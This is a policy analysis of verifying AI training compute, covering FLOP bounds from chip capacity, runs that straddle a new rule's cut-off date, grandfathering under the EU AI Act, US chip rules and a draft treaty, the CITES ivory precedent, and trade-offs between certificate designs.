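To show that a developer used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a verifier needs evidence of that much work and can ignore everything else. To show that it used at most 3 × 10^25, the verifier has to rule out any further work, including work the developer never mentioned. Shavit accordingly treats proof that a forbidden run did not happen as partly a matter of proving which runs did. A transcript is naturally suited to the lower bound:

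FLOP in a verified transcript ≤ total FLOP ≤ the most that all available chips could have done

The upper bound comes from the chips' capacity. Suppose a company had 10,000 H100s and trained a model within a period of 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. At their peak speed the chips could have done at most

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This rules out a run of 10^26 FLOP. With 20,000 H100s, the maximum is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same argument can't rule out such a run. At 40% utilisation those chips would have done only 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the verifier would need evidence of the utilisation to use that figure.

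The company might still succeed by accounting for some of the chips' time. If invoices and usage records show that half of the GPU-hours went to answering customers' queries, the other half could have contributed at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP to training. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such an argument is hard to make with most methods of classifying what chips were doing.

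The bound for 10,000 chips also depends on the number format. The peak of 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to 1.5 × 10^26, so the certificate could not show that the run stayed below a threshold of 10^26. A verifier with the training code can check the format by rerunning a segment. If only bills survive, the verifier should assume the faster format. The ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed also varies between chips. Vladimir Nesov puts it at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

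The calculation also assumes that no other chips took part. In the worst case, with every chip at its peak for all 90 days, about 3,000 undeclared H100s would bring the total to 10^26. If all the chips ran at a more realistic 40%, it would take about 22,500. A small omission from the opening inventory therefore matters less at this threshold than at a lower one. But Shavit warns that older chips that governments cannot find or modify limit how small a run any monitoring system can reliably detect.

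The 90 days also have to include all the training that counts. A model that started from an older checkpoint, or learned from a teacher model trained the previous year, may owe much of its ability to earlier computation. This problem is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use significant compute to generate synthetic data, train models on other models' outputs, and teach models to reason.

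A full transcript of pre-training can therefore be accurate and still leave out much of the total computation. Casper and colleagues would also count a project's discarded branches, because developers often train several versions and keep the best. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded branches and repeated operations. The capacity bound has an advantage here because it covers everything the declared chips did in the period, whether or not the developer kept the result. It does not cover answers bought from another company's model. The buyer may not know how much computation those answers took, but Casper and colleagues note that the invoice shows the price, and a verifier can use that for a rough estimate.

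### A run that is 60% complete

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The run takes 146 days. A rule takes effect on day 88, when the developer has done 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has 2 × 10^25 left.

On that day the developer pauses after a training step and publishes a Merkle root that covers the current weights, the optimiser state, the training code and settings, and the remaining data in the order it will be used. The optimiser decides how far to move each weight. The most common type, Adam, does this using two running averages of recent gradients for each weight. If the commitment left these averages out, the developer could later invent values for them to explain a change that undeclared data had really caused. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the averages take up about 3,200 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, four times as much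 as a 16-bit copy of the weights.

The developer can also give the rest of the run some of the protection that the first part lacked. Choi and colleagues describe a variant of their scheme for developers who receive their data in batches. Each new batch gets its own seed, derived from its hashed contents, and training continues from the current weights in the order the seed determines. A developer in the middle of a run can treat the remaining data as a new batch, and then cannot choose the order of that data to steer the weights towards a model it has trained elsewhere.

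For the next 58 days, the developer records the run as the rule requires, with workload certificates, regular checkpoints or an outside network record. At the end, a verifier reruns a sample of segments and can certify that the developer started from the checkpoint committed on the cut-off date, trained it with the declared code and data for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and reached the finished weights, identified by their hash. The certificate should list the other 3 × 10^25 FLOP separately as the developer's claim, along with the evidence for it.

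The origin of the starting checkpoint remains unproved. The developer may have trained it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as declared, or with 9 × 10^25. It may have used forbidden data or stolen the weights from a competitor. In each case the developer could pass every check on the later segment, because those checks take the starting checkpoint as given. A glued transcript normally has a jump at the join, but here the join falls where the verifier's evidence begins, so there is no jump to find. More training after the cut-off date would increase the certified share of the run but provide no further evidence about its start.

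How much this matters depends on the threshold. The certified part alone is twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model is over that threshold whatever its earlier history. For a threshold of 10^26, the answer depends on the earlier history, and old records can help establish it. If custody records and bills show that the developer had only these 10,000 chips, the chips could have done at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the first 88 days. Adding the certified 2 × 10^25 gives a maximum of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If checkpoints from the first part also pass a rerun, the total is at least 5 × 10^25. But the maximum holds only if the run started from random weights on day 1, and no commitment exists from that day.

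### How well outsiders can estimate a finished run

An outsider without access to a developer's records can try to infer training compute from a model's price, speed and test results. Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that such estimates can be far off. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that public estimates of its Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish had made the same disclosure that day. According to IT之家, some of the 2026 models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and many had used far less compute than that.

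Nesov then revised an estimate for Claude Opus 4.x, a series of Anthropic models. The table shows both versions. The token counts and total FLOP follow from the other figures by the usual rule of six FLOP per token for each weight the model uses on that token.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per such weight | 120 | 60 |
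| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of the training cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The estimates differ by a factor of four, and a threshold of 10^26 lies between them. Nesov had based the earlier estimate partly on Anthropic's prices for the model's answers and its likely profit margin. The smaller model can fit the same prices if the chips that produce the answers run at about 40% of capacity, rather than the 60–70% Nesov had assumed. An outsider therefore could not have determined from prices alone which side of the threshold the model was on.

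Nesov revised the estimate to fit Anthropic's figure, so the revised estimate does not confirm that figure. Either many outside estimates were much too high or the company's statement is wrong, and public information is not enough to tell which. The statement is also vague about individual models, since it covers "most" of those released in 2026. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26.

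Test results are also a poor guide to how much pre-training a model has had. Kaplan compared models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text before later training, with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876, which indicates stronger pre-training, but scored 137. These scores would suggest that o3 had more pre-training than GPT-4.5. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss.

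The post that started the LessWrong discussion called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If dangerous models need less computation than people thought, governments may have to lower their thresholds, and the capacity bound would rule out a prohibited run at fewer companies. Over 90 days, the bound can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at any company with fewer than about 13,000 H100s, but it can rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP only at companies with fewer than about 1,300. Nesov was less pessimistic, arguing that much depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require.

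### Records to keep now

No general rule yet requires developers to keep a full transcript, but a developer that deletes its records now may not be able to support its claims later. The table lists what a developer would need for the checks described above.

| Record | Later use |
|---|---|
| Training code, settings, random seeds, software versions and chip type | Rerunning segments |
| All training data in order, with a hash of each item | Rerunning segments and testing memorisation |
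| Initial weights, and regular checkpoints with the optimiser state | Testing where the run began and how it continued |
| An itemised compute log, including failed runs, discarded branches, teacher models and synthetic data | Applying whichever counting rule a law adopts |
| A dated list of all chips owned or rented | Calculating the capacity bound |
| Cloud bills, power readings, shipping papers and customers' usage records | Checking the developer's log against outside evidence |

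The compute log should be more detailed than any current rule requires, because nobody knows which items a future rule will count. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify every estimate and exemption in a form that an auditor can check. They would exempt, for example, work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of the training data. A developer that records only a total could not later subtract exempt work or add a category it had left out.

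Storage is affordable if the developer keeps a moderate number of checkpoints. A hundred checkpoints of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, including the optimiser's averages, would take up about 405,000 gigabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per thousand gigabytes a month, this would cost about $8,100 a month, very little compared with the cost of the run. Keeping only the hashes would be cheaper, but it works only if the training software gives exactly the same result every time, because a hash cannot show that a recomputed checkpoint is nearly the same as the original.

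A developer may still have to delete some data, for instance because a court orders it in a copyright case. The developer should then keep the hashes of the deleted items and a record of the reason, so that a later verifier can tell a documented gap from an unexplained one.

A developer can publish a Merkle root of all these records every week, in one numbered series, without revealing their contents. An independent witness would make the series more convincing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and proposes to report how it allocates its compute. Such evaluators could compare each week's log with the activity they see on the clusters, countersign the root, and keep an encrypted copy of the log outside the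 company in case the original disappears.

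## How should a rule treat models and runs that predate it?

A developer in the middle of a training run can keep perfect records from now on and still be unable to prove where its starting checkpoint came from. A rule that accepts checkpoints of unproven origin will let some dishonest developers through, while one that rejects them will penalise honest developers for not keeping records that nobody had asked for. Many laws deal with this problem by grandfathering, or exempting what existed before the rule from all or part of it. The first AI rules and proposals differ widely in how much they exempt.

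### Where the objection to retroactive rules applies

A government can do three things about a model that a company trained before the rule. It can punish the company for the training. It can place duties on whoever holds or sells the model now, such as keeping the weights secure. Or it can leave the model alone and regulate only further training.

Punishing people for past runs faces the strongest legal objection, because nobody can obey a law that does not exist yet. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make an act a crime after someone has committed it, and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar ban. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP was legal in 2025, a law passed in 2027 cannot make the engineers criminals for it.

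Legislators have more freedom to impose duties on existing models. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court asked whether a law attaches new legal consequences to events that were over before it passed. A duty to keep weights secure should pass that test, since the company holds the weights today and could delete them instead. A fine for having no signed log of last year's training probably would not, because the company can no longer make one. A duty to describe the training data falls in between and depends largely on whether the data still exist, because a duty that a company can no longer meet is in effect a penalty for the past.

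Rules on further training are the easiest to defend, because the developer can obey them by stopping, but stopping can be expensive. In the earlier example, a developer's run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s is 60% complete on the cut-off date, after 88 days, with 58 days to go. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the developer has spent about $42 million on computing. That is a good argument for a transition period, but companies seldom have a legal right to keep the rules under which they invested.

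Similarly, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally does not bind a country regarding acts or situations that ended before it took effect. A training run that finished last year has ended, but storing its weights is a continuing situation.

### Two more years in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats models according to when they reached the European market, not when their training began. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page with the official timeline, still gave this deadline in April 2026.

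An unfinished run gets no such period. Suppose the cut-off date in the example had been 2 August 2025. The run had already passed 10^25 FLOP, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks if it meant to sell the model in Europe. Developers who expected difficulties were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had never marketed a model with systemic risk, and it could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

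Developers that released a model just before the cut-off therefore gained one more year without fines. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it apparently did not think the extra year was worth rushing the release.

Under the guidelines, providers of models marketed before the date also do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, when this is impossible for something done in the past, when some information about the training data is unavailable, or when retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and in the public summary of their training data. This resembles registering an old chip with a list of the gaps in its history.

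The concession is sensible but has two weaknesses. A provider that deliberately deleted awkward records can describe them as unavailable, just like one that lost them in a server failure. A rule could reduce this problem by excusing only losses from before lawmakers announced it. The concession also covers only models already on the market, although a developer in mid-run could have lost its early records in the same way.

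A larger gap comes from how the Commission defines a model. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The 2027 deadline covers older models throughout their lifecycle. Read together, these provisions would let a provider that marketed a model in July 2025 train it much further and still wait until August 2027 to comply.

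The guidelines could count versions with considerably different capabilities as a single model. They would do so for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much higher-scoring o3 if both came from one pre-training run, which their similar pre-training losses suggest but do not prove. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

The Commission treats further training by another company differently. That company becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Suppose the developer in the example sold its model when training was 60% complete, and the buyer did the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is two-thirds of the original 3 × 10^25, so the buyer would become the provider of a modified model and could not rely on the seller's earlier date. Its documentation would need to cover only its own modification.

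If the buyer does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the seller's records would raise the limit to 10^25, three times as high, so buyers have a good reason to ask for them.

### What the American chip rule does about the past

The American rule of November 2026 on renting out advanced chips has separate provisions for shipments in progress, existing data centres and past exports.

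Chips already in transit when the rule came out could travel under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale. This is the rule's closest equivalent to a provision for unfinished training runs. Unlike a shipment that turns back and delivers nothing, a run that stops early still leaves a usable model. With 30 more days, the developer in the example would reach about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80% of its planned compute. The model would probably be somewhat worse than one from a run planned for that length, because developers usually make weight changes smaller on a schedule timed to the run's planned end.

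*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Because this threat concerns future chip deliveries, the objection to retroactive punishment hardly applies. But 90 days is long enough for a Chinese company renting 10,000 H100s to finish the last 58 days of the example run.

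The clause is also unclear. WilmerHale points out that it does not define "significant" or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift for a data centre. The agency seems to mean the rule's general threshold of 12 million TPP.

The most controversial passage concerns exports before November 2026. A control from October 2023 requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. Holland & Knight report that the agency now says this control "has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. On this reading, it also covered chips for a data centre in Malaysia if a Chinese company rented more than half of the centre's computing power. The agency advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

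National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this position retroactive because it turns rentals that seemed legal into evidence of violations going back to 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past data centres contestable. Companies had some official basis for believing that such rentals were legal. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency first advised in 2009 that such services were outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

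The agency can answer that the words "for an entity" were in the regulation all along, and that its earlier opinions concerned renting computing power, not exporting chips. That may be enough to support the new reading for future exports, but it is a weak basis for penalties, because a company can reasonably say it had no fair warning. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency generally needs express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules.

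The best evidence about earlier training runs is in developers' own logs. No developer will volunteer its logs if a regulator may later make a similar move, reinterpreting an old rule and using the logs to prove a violation.

### A lower limit for older models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no grace period for training. It bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Post-training normally means the further training of a model after pre-training, but the treaty counts any training of an AI "created" before the agreement took effect as post-training. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of the treaty with the same definition.

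The stricter limit is meant to address the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, so a treaty can't stop people from using them. It can still stop anyone from greatly improving them, because that takes a large cluster.

The draft does not define "created", so it is unclear how it treats unfinished runs. It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things. A checkpoint from 60% of the way through a run can do many such tasks, so it may already be an AI the developer has created. But one could also argue that the developer creates the AI only by finishing the run. The table shows when the choice between these readings matters.

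| FLOP before and after the agreement takes effect | If the checkpoint is an existing AI | If the run is simply unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 done, 2 × 10^25 left | Banned, since the rest exceeds 10^23 | Banned, since the total exceeds 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^23 done, 3 × 10^23 left | Banned, since the rest exceeds 10^23 | Allowed with the inspectors' approval, at a total of 8 × 10^23 |
| 1.5 × 10^24 done, 5 × 10^22 left | Allowed with the inspectors' approval | Banned, since the total exceeds 10^24 |

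The run in the example has to stop under either reading. If its checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer may do another 10^23 FLOP, which its cluster would finish in seven hours. For smaller runs the two readings give opposite results, and each developer would argue for the one that let it continue. Stating in the rule that every checkpoint saved before the date counts as an existing AI would settle the matter.

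The draft also leaves a gap by setting its limits for each run without saying that compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so on paper the developer could complete the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a little over 2,000 runs of 42 minutes each. Inspectors monitoring the cluster would presumably object, but a running total for each model would be a better safeguard.

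The lower limit also reverses the usual incentive under an exemption, which is to make a new model look old. Once the treaty is in force, developers gain by making an old model look new, because a new run may use ten times as much computation. A developer could start from old weights and claim that they were random. Inspectors would therefore need to check the initial weights of every new run, for example by recomputing them from a declared seed.

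Developers have an incentive to train as much as they can before the treaty takes effect, because they may keep whatever they have trained by then. Each extra day on the example cluster adds 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times what the draft would later allow for the model.

### Certificates for old ivory

The closest precedent for certifying that something predates a rule comes from the wildlife trade. Since 1975, CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, has required permits to trade listed animals and plants and products made from them. Many people already owned ivory, furs and stuffed animals by then, so Article VII exempts those items.

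Under the provision quoted in CITES's *Implementation of Article VII, paragraph 2, concerning 'pre-Convention' specimens*, the Management Authority of the exporting country, usually its wildlife agency, must be "satisfied" that a specimen was acquired before the convention's provisions applied to it. If the specimen has crossed a border before, the re-exporting country's authority decides. The authority then issues a certificate, which replaces the usual permits. The provision does not specify what evidence is sufficient.

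It was also unclear which date counted. A CITES paper from 1985 explained that a re-exporting country could read the words as "imported into my country before it became a Party". A dealer could therefore have moved freshly poached tusks to a country outside the convention, waited for it to join, and re-exported them as old. By 1985 the parties had closed this loophole by defining "acquired" so that it didn't matter whether the re-exporting country was a member at the time of import.

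Under the present CITES recommendation, the date that counts is when the parties first listed the species, so tightening the controls later does not create new exemptions. Compute rules will need a similar provision. Suppose a government regulates runs above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and lowers the threshold to 10^24 in 2030. It has to decide whether a model trained in 2029 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP counts as older than the rule. Under the CITES approach it would not, because the first rule on training computation dates from 2027. That would be harsh on a developer that obeyed the threshold then in force, so a fair rule might give the developer new duties for the model but no penalty.

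Current CITES guidance also says that if nobody can prove when an animal was taken from the wild, the earliest date on which someone provably possessed it counts instead. For a checkpoint, the equivalent would be the date of the first published hash or other outside record. A proposal for ivory would have gone further and refused the exemption to any piece if an authority could not establish either its exact date or a latest possible date.

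*What are the requirements for a pre-Convention specimen?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that implements the convention in the United States, allows trade only if the importing country will accept the exporting country's certificate. The right to refuse a certificate gives some protection against a careless or corrupt authority, and governments could keep the same right for training runs that predate a rule.

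Even with these refinements, the exemption has worked poorly. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 13.6 (Rev. CoP16)* says that a 1985 definition only partly solved "difficulties, both of a technical and of a more fundamental nature". Ivory was a particular concern because dealers held large stocks of it. When the parties considered changing the definition again in 1989, CITES's *Definition of the term "Pre-Convention Specimen"* discussed stockpiles in both producer and consumer countries.

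The best-known abuse followed a related amnesty in 1986, when CITES allowed countries to register existing stocks of ivory so that dealers could sell them legally. Burundi, which had almost no wild elephants, registered about 90 tonnes, much of it from poached animals. Registration made this ivory more valuable. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, later found that traders were using the paperwork to cover new shipments. Traders could use one certificate for many tusks if nobody had tied it to a particular tusk.

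Model certificates can avoid that last problem, because a hash identifies one exact set of weights. But models are harder to certify than ivory in other respects. Laboratories can date ivory from traces of the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s, but weights contain no comparable record of their age. A developer can also keep training a model after it has been certified, whereas a tusk stops growing. The American wildlife rules deny the exemption to offspring born after the species came under the convention. A certificate for an old model should likewise cover only the weights as they were on the cut-off date.

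### Six options for an unfinished run

Suppose a government bans runs above 10^25 FLOP unless a certificate covers them from the first step. The developer in the example cannot meet this condition, because no outsider observed the first 88 days of its run. The table shows what would happen to the run under six possible transitional rules.

| Option | What happens to the run | What a developer gains by rushing or backdating |
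|---|---|---|
| Full exemption for earlier runs | It finishes without any checks | An exemption for every run it can pass off as old |
| Exemption on proof of an early start | It finishes if the records convince the authority | The same, if its forgery is good enough |
| Grace period of 180 days | It finishes with 122 days to spare | Little from backdating, but all the training it can fit into the period |
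| Provisional certificate | It finishes under observation, and the authority decides later | Little, if the authority fixes the permitted total early |
| Cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training | It stops after seven hours | All the training it can do before the date |
| Suspension until checked | It stops on day 88, perhaps for good | Freedom from checks, if it can claim the run had already finished |

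A full exemption is simple and protects every honest investment, but it encourages developers to begin runs just to qualify. A developer could carry out the first step of a planned 10^27 FLOP run the evening before the rule takes effect and spend the next three years finishing it. The developer could also start a new run from an old checkpoint and call it a continuation of the old run. Old checkpoints would then be valuable as permits to train, and companies might start selling them.

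Requiring proof of an early start prevents only the clumsiest of these tricks, because a developer that made a token start can prove it. An honest developer that deleted its early checkpoints to save storage may also fail the test. The exemption works better if it covers a particular plan, with a stated dataset and total FLOP, that the developer committed to before the government announced the rule. Few developers will have published such a commitment, so the authority would have to accept weaker evidence, such as chip contracts and internal budgets.

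With a grace period, the authority does not have to investigate the past. A grace period suits duties that take time to fulfil, such as improving security or writing documentation, but it suits a limit on training much less well. In 180 days the example cluster could do 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to finish the current run and most of another the same size. The EU partly avoided this problem by giving the extra time only to models already on the market.

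American export control already uses a provisional status. Under a rule for chip designers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) may treat companies that have applied for approval as authorised for 180 days. A provisional certificate for a training run could work similarly. The developer would commit to its checkpoint and remaining data, finish the run under observation, and hand over its older records while the authority investigates. The certificate would expire if the developer did not cooperate.

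The developer should also have to keep the weights in a monitored data centre until the authority makes its final decision, because the authority cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Temporary permissions tend to last. The April 2026 notice that describes the 180-day status for chip designers also extended the deadline for applying.

A cap is the easiest of the six to verify because it depends only on computation after the cut-off date, so the authority does not need to know how the developer made the starting checkpoint. But choosing the right size is hard. A cap of 10^23 stops the example run almost at once, while one of 2 × 10^25 lets it finish. Even a low cap leaves some room for progress through reinforcement learning.

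Suspension protects best against a dangerous model, but leaving 10,000 H100s idle costs $480,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. Much of the checking could be quick, however. Under the inspectors' supervision, the suspended cluster could repeat a random 3% of the run's first 88 days in less than three days. The larger problem is deciding when the checks are complete. If the rule requires proof of the checkpoint's whole history, which no check can provide, the suspension becomes a permanent ban. The rule therefore has to state in advance which evidence will be enough.

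For an ordinary threshold rule, the best compromise seems to be a provisional certificate with a cap at the developer's planned total compute. This lets an honest developer finish its run and limits a dishonest one's gain to the compute left in its plan. Governments that believe a single further model could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues do, would reasonably choose a low cap or a suspension, because one mistaken approval would do far more harm than leaving many clusters idle.

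### The time between announcement and cut-off

All six options give developers some reason to act before the cut-off date, and that incentive grows with the length of notice. The American chip rule became public on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, which left little time to rush chips abroad. The AI Act entered into force a year before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Short notice prevents a rush but leaves companies no time to prepare. It is also impossible for a treaty, because countries negotiate for months or years.

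A treaty can set the cutoff for its exemption earlier than the date its limits take effect. Suppose governments announce on 1 March that limits will apply from 1 September. They could require developers to register every run in progress, with its planned total compute, by 15 March, and exempt nothing that started after 1 March. A developer that begins a large run in June would know that the run has to stop in September. This does not punish past conduct, because training in June remains legal and the rule only limits who may continue after 1 September.

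Some developers will have a further reason to stay silent, such as having trained on smuggled chips or failed to report a run under an earlier law. An amnesty could get these runs reported. It should be offered only once and cover only conduct from before its announcement, since developers who expect another amnesty with the next threshold will see little risk in violating the current threshold. The Burundi registration is a warning against also certifying these runs as legitimate. A developer that comes forward could be spared a fine, but its certificate would still list the model's origin as unknown and any cap on further training would still apply.

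## What does each certificate design give up?

Most proposals for certifying new runs are versions or mixtures of three designs. The first is signed declarations with audits, in which a developer signs an account of each large run and an auditor compares it with the company's records. The second is a chip registry with inspections, in which officials track the hardware and calculate how much computation its owners could have done. The third is technical proof of each run, in which the developer supplies evidence that a verifier can test by computation, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a transcript the verifier can use for reruns.

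| | Signed declarations with audits | Chip registry with inspections | Technical proof of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Catches careless developers, but seldom one that hides a run | Good on where declared chips are, weak on what they computed | Strong for the declared run, no evidence about others |
| Cost | Auditors' and engineers' time | Hundreds of inspectors, plus location servers | Extra computation for every run, after years of research |
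| Delay before use | Months | One to two years, mainly for the opening inventory | At least three years for zero-knowledge proofs, less for reruns |
| Secrecy | Auditors read logs, code and invoices | Owners reveal sites, but not models | As little as pass or fail with a proof, but reruns need data and weights |
| Coverage | Any kind of training the developer declares | Every registered chip | Mainly pre-training so far |
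| Older hardware | Works with any chip | Accepts old chips, with gaps in their history | Reruns work on old chips, but hardware signatures may need new ones |

The delays are rough judgements, since nobody has built a worldwide registry or proved a frontier run.

Only declarations could be in force by next spring, and they are the easiest to satisfy on paper. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, and kept its own separate one. A compute figure is harder to game than a risk report because it has to match bills and chip counts. A registry supplies the chip counts, so declarations and a registry together make a reasonable domestic system. Rival states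 would also want technical proof, since neither would trust the other's auditors.

For older hardware, the best technical option may be equipment outside the chips. Baker and colleagues note that insecure chips may need replacing before verification can rely on built-in security features. Owners could instead fit existing hardware with power meters or with network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. But the strongest taps require redesigned equipment around the chip, and the meters probably require a separate trusted cluster to analyse the results.

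### Detail against trade secrets

Auditors want detailed certificates so they can check the figures against each other, but developers resist because competitors can use the same figures to work out ones that were withheld. If Meta had kept the size of Llama 3.1 405B secret but published its total training FLOP and number of training tokens, anyone could have calculated the size.

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the company's figures put it at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic and OpenAI also both promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi writes that evaluators are getting less because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect.

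One design certifies only a yes or no, such as "below 10^26 FLOP". If the threshold later falls to 10^25, that certificate can't show whether the run was below the new limit. The developer should therefore also keep the detailed record, encrypted, and put its hash in the certificate, so that a verifier can later check other claims against the same data. An encrypted archive of every large run would be a target for theft, so the key should be stored separately.

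### One issuer or several

A single issuer would apply one counting rule, and cheats couldn't look for a more careless issuer. But it would also know every large laboratory's plans, could delay a company it disliked, and would be a single point of failure. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers then stopped trusting all the company's certificates, so honest customers, including Dutch government agencies, had to replace theirs quickly.

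Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could centralise both information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computation and using methods that keep the underlying data confidential. Splitting the issuer's job would also help. If three bodies examine each application, two signatures are enough, and each body independently makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, at least two will be wrong in only 0.7% of cases. This reduces both false approvals and false refusals. But the bodies need separate evidence as well as separate staff. If all three rely on Nvidia's list of genuine firmware, one false entry could mislead them all.

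### Chips that refuse uncertified work

Offline licensing would enforce a rule quickly and automatically, because chips would stop working properly without a valid licence. That speed is attractive because 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days, which is probably less time than an inspector would need to write a report.

Requiring chips to renew a licence will sometimes stop honest work. Suppose each of 10,000 chips renews its licence every hour, and renewal wrongly fails once in a million attempts. One chip would then stop by mistake about every four days. A training run could tolerate that, since Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to its technical report. A failure that affects all the chips at once is the serious danger. If the licence server breaks down or a government withholds renewals, every chip stops, including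 any that a hospital is using.

Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. How well this works depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If two rival states must both sign a stop order, each can protect its own companies by refusing, and if both must sign every licence renewal, each can shut down the other's data centres the same way. Neither rule is acceptable for all computing. A more defensible design would automatically refuse only new training jobs above a certain size when the parties disagree, and let existing jobs and services to customers continue until more than one party had approved a stop.

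### When an honest run fails the test

Suppose developers complete 1,000 honest runs and 5 that violate the rule. A test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. On average it produces

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

violations caught = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

The test gives the right answer for 98% of runs, but more than four in five of its flags are false. Violations are so rare that even with a small error rate, the honest runs flagged by mistake outnumber them.

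A verifier could use a less sensitive test or add a second test. In the table, the less sensitive test catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of honest runs. The second test is as accurate as the original and checks only the runs already flagged.

| Procedure | False alarms | Violations caught | Violations missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original test | 20 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
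| Less sensitive test | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 64% |
| Original test plus an independent one | 0.4 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Suppose half of the 20 honest runs set off both tests for the same reason, such as faulty chips that slow down the work. Ten false alarms would then survive the second test, and only 28% of the remaining flags would be correct. The 2% rate also has to apply to a whole run. If a monitor checks once a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, it will flag 45% of honest 60-day runs at least once.

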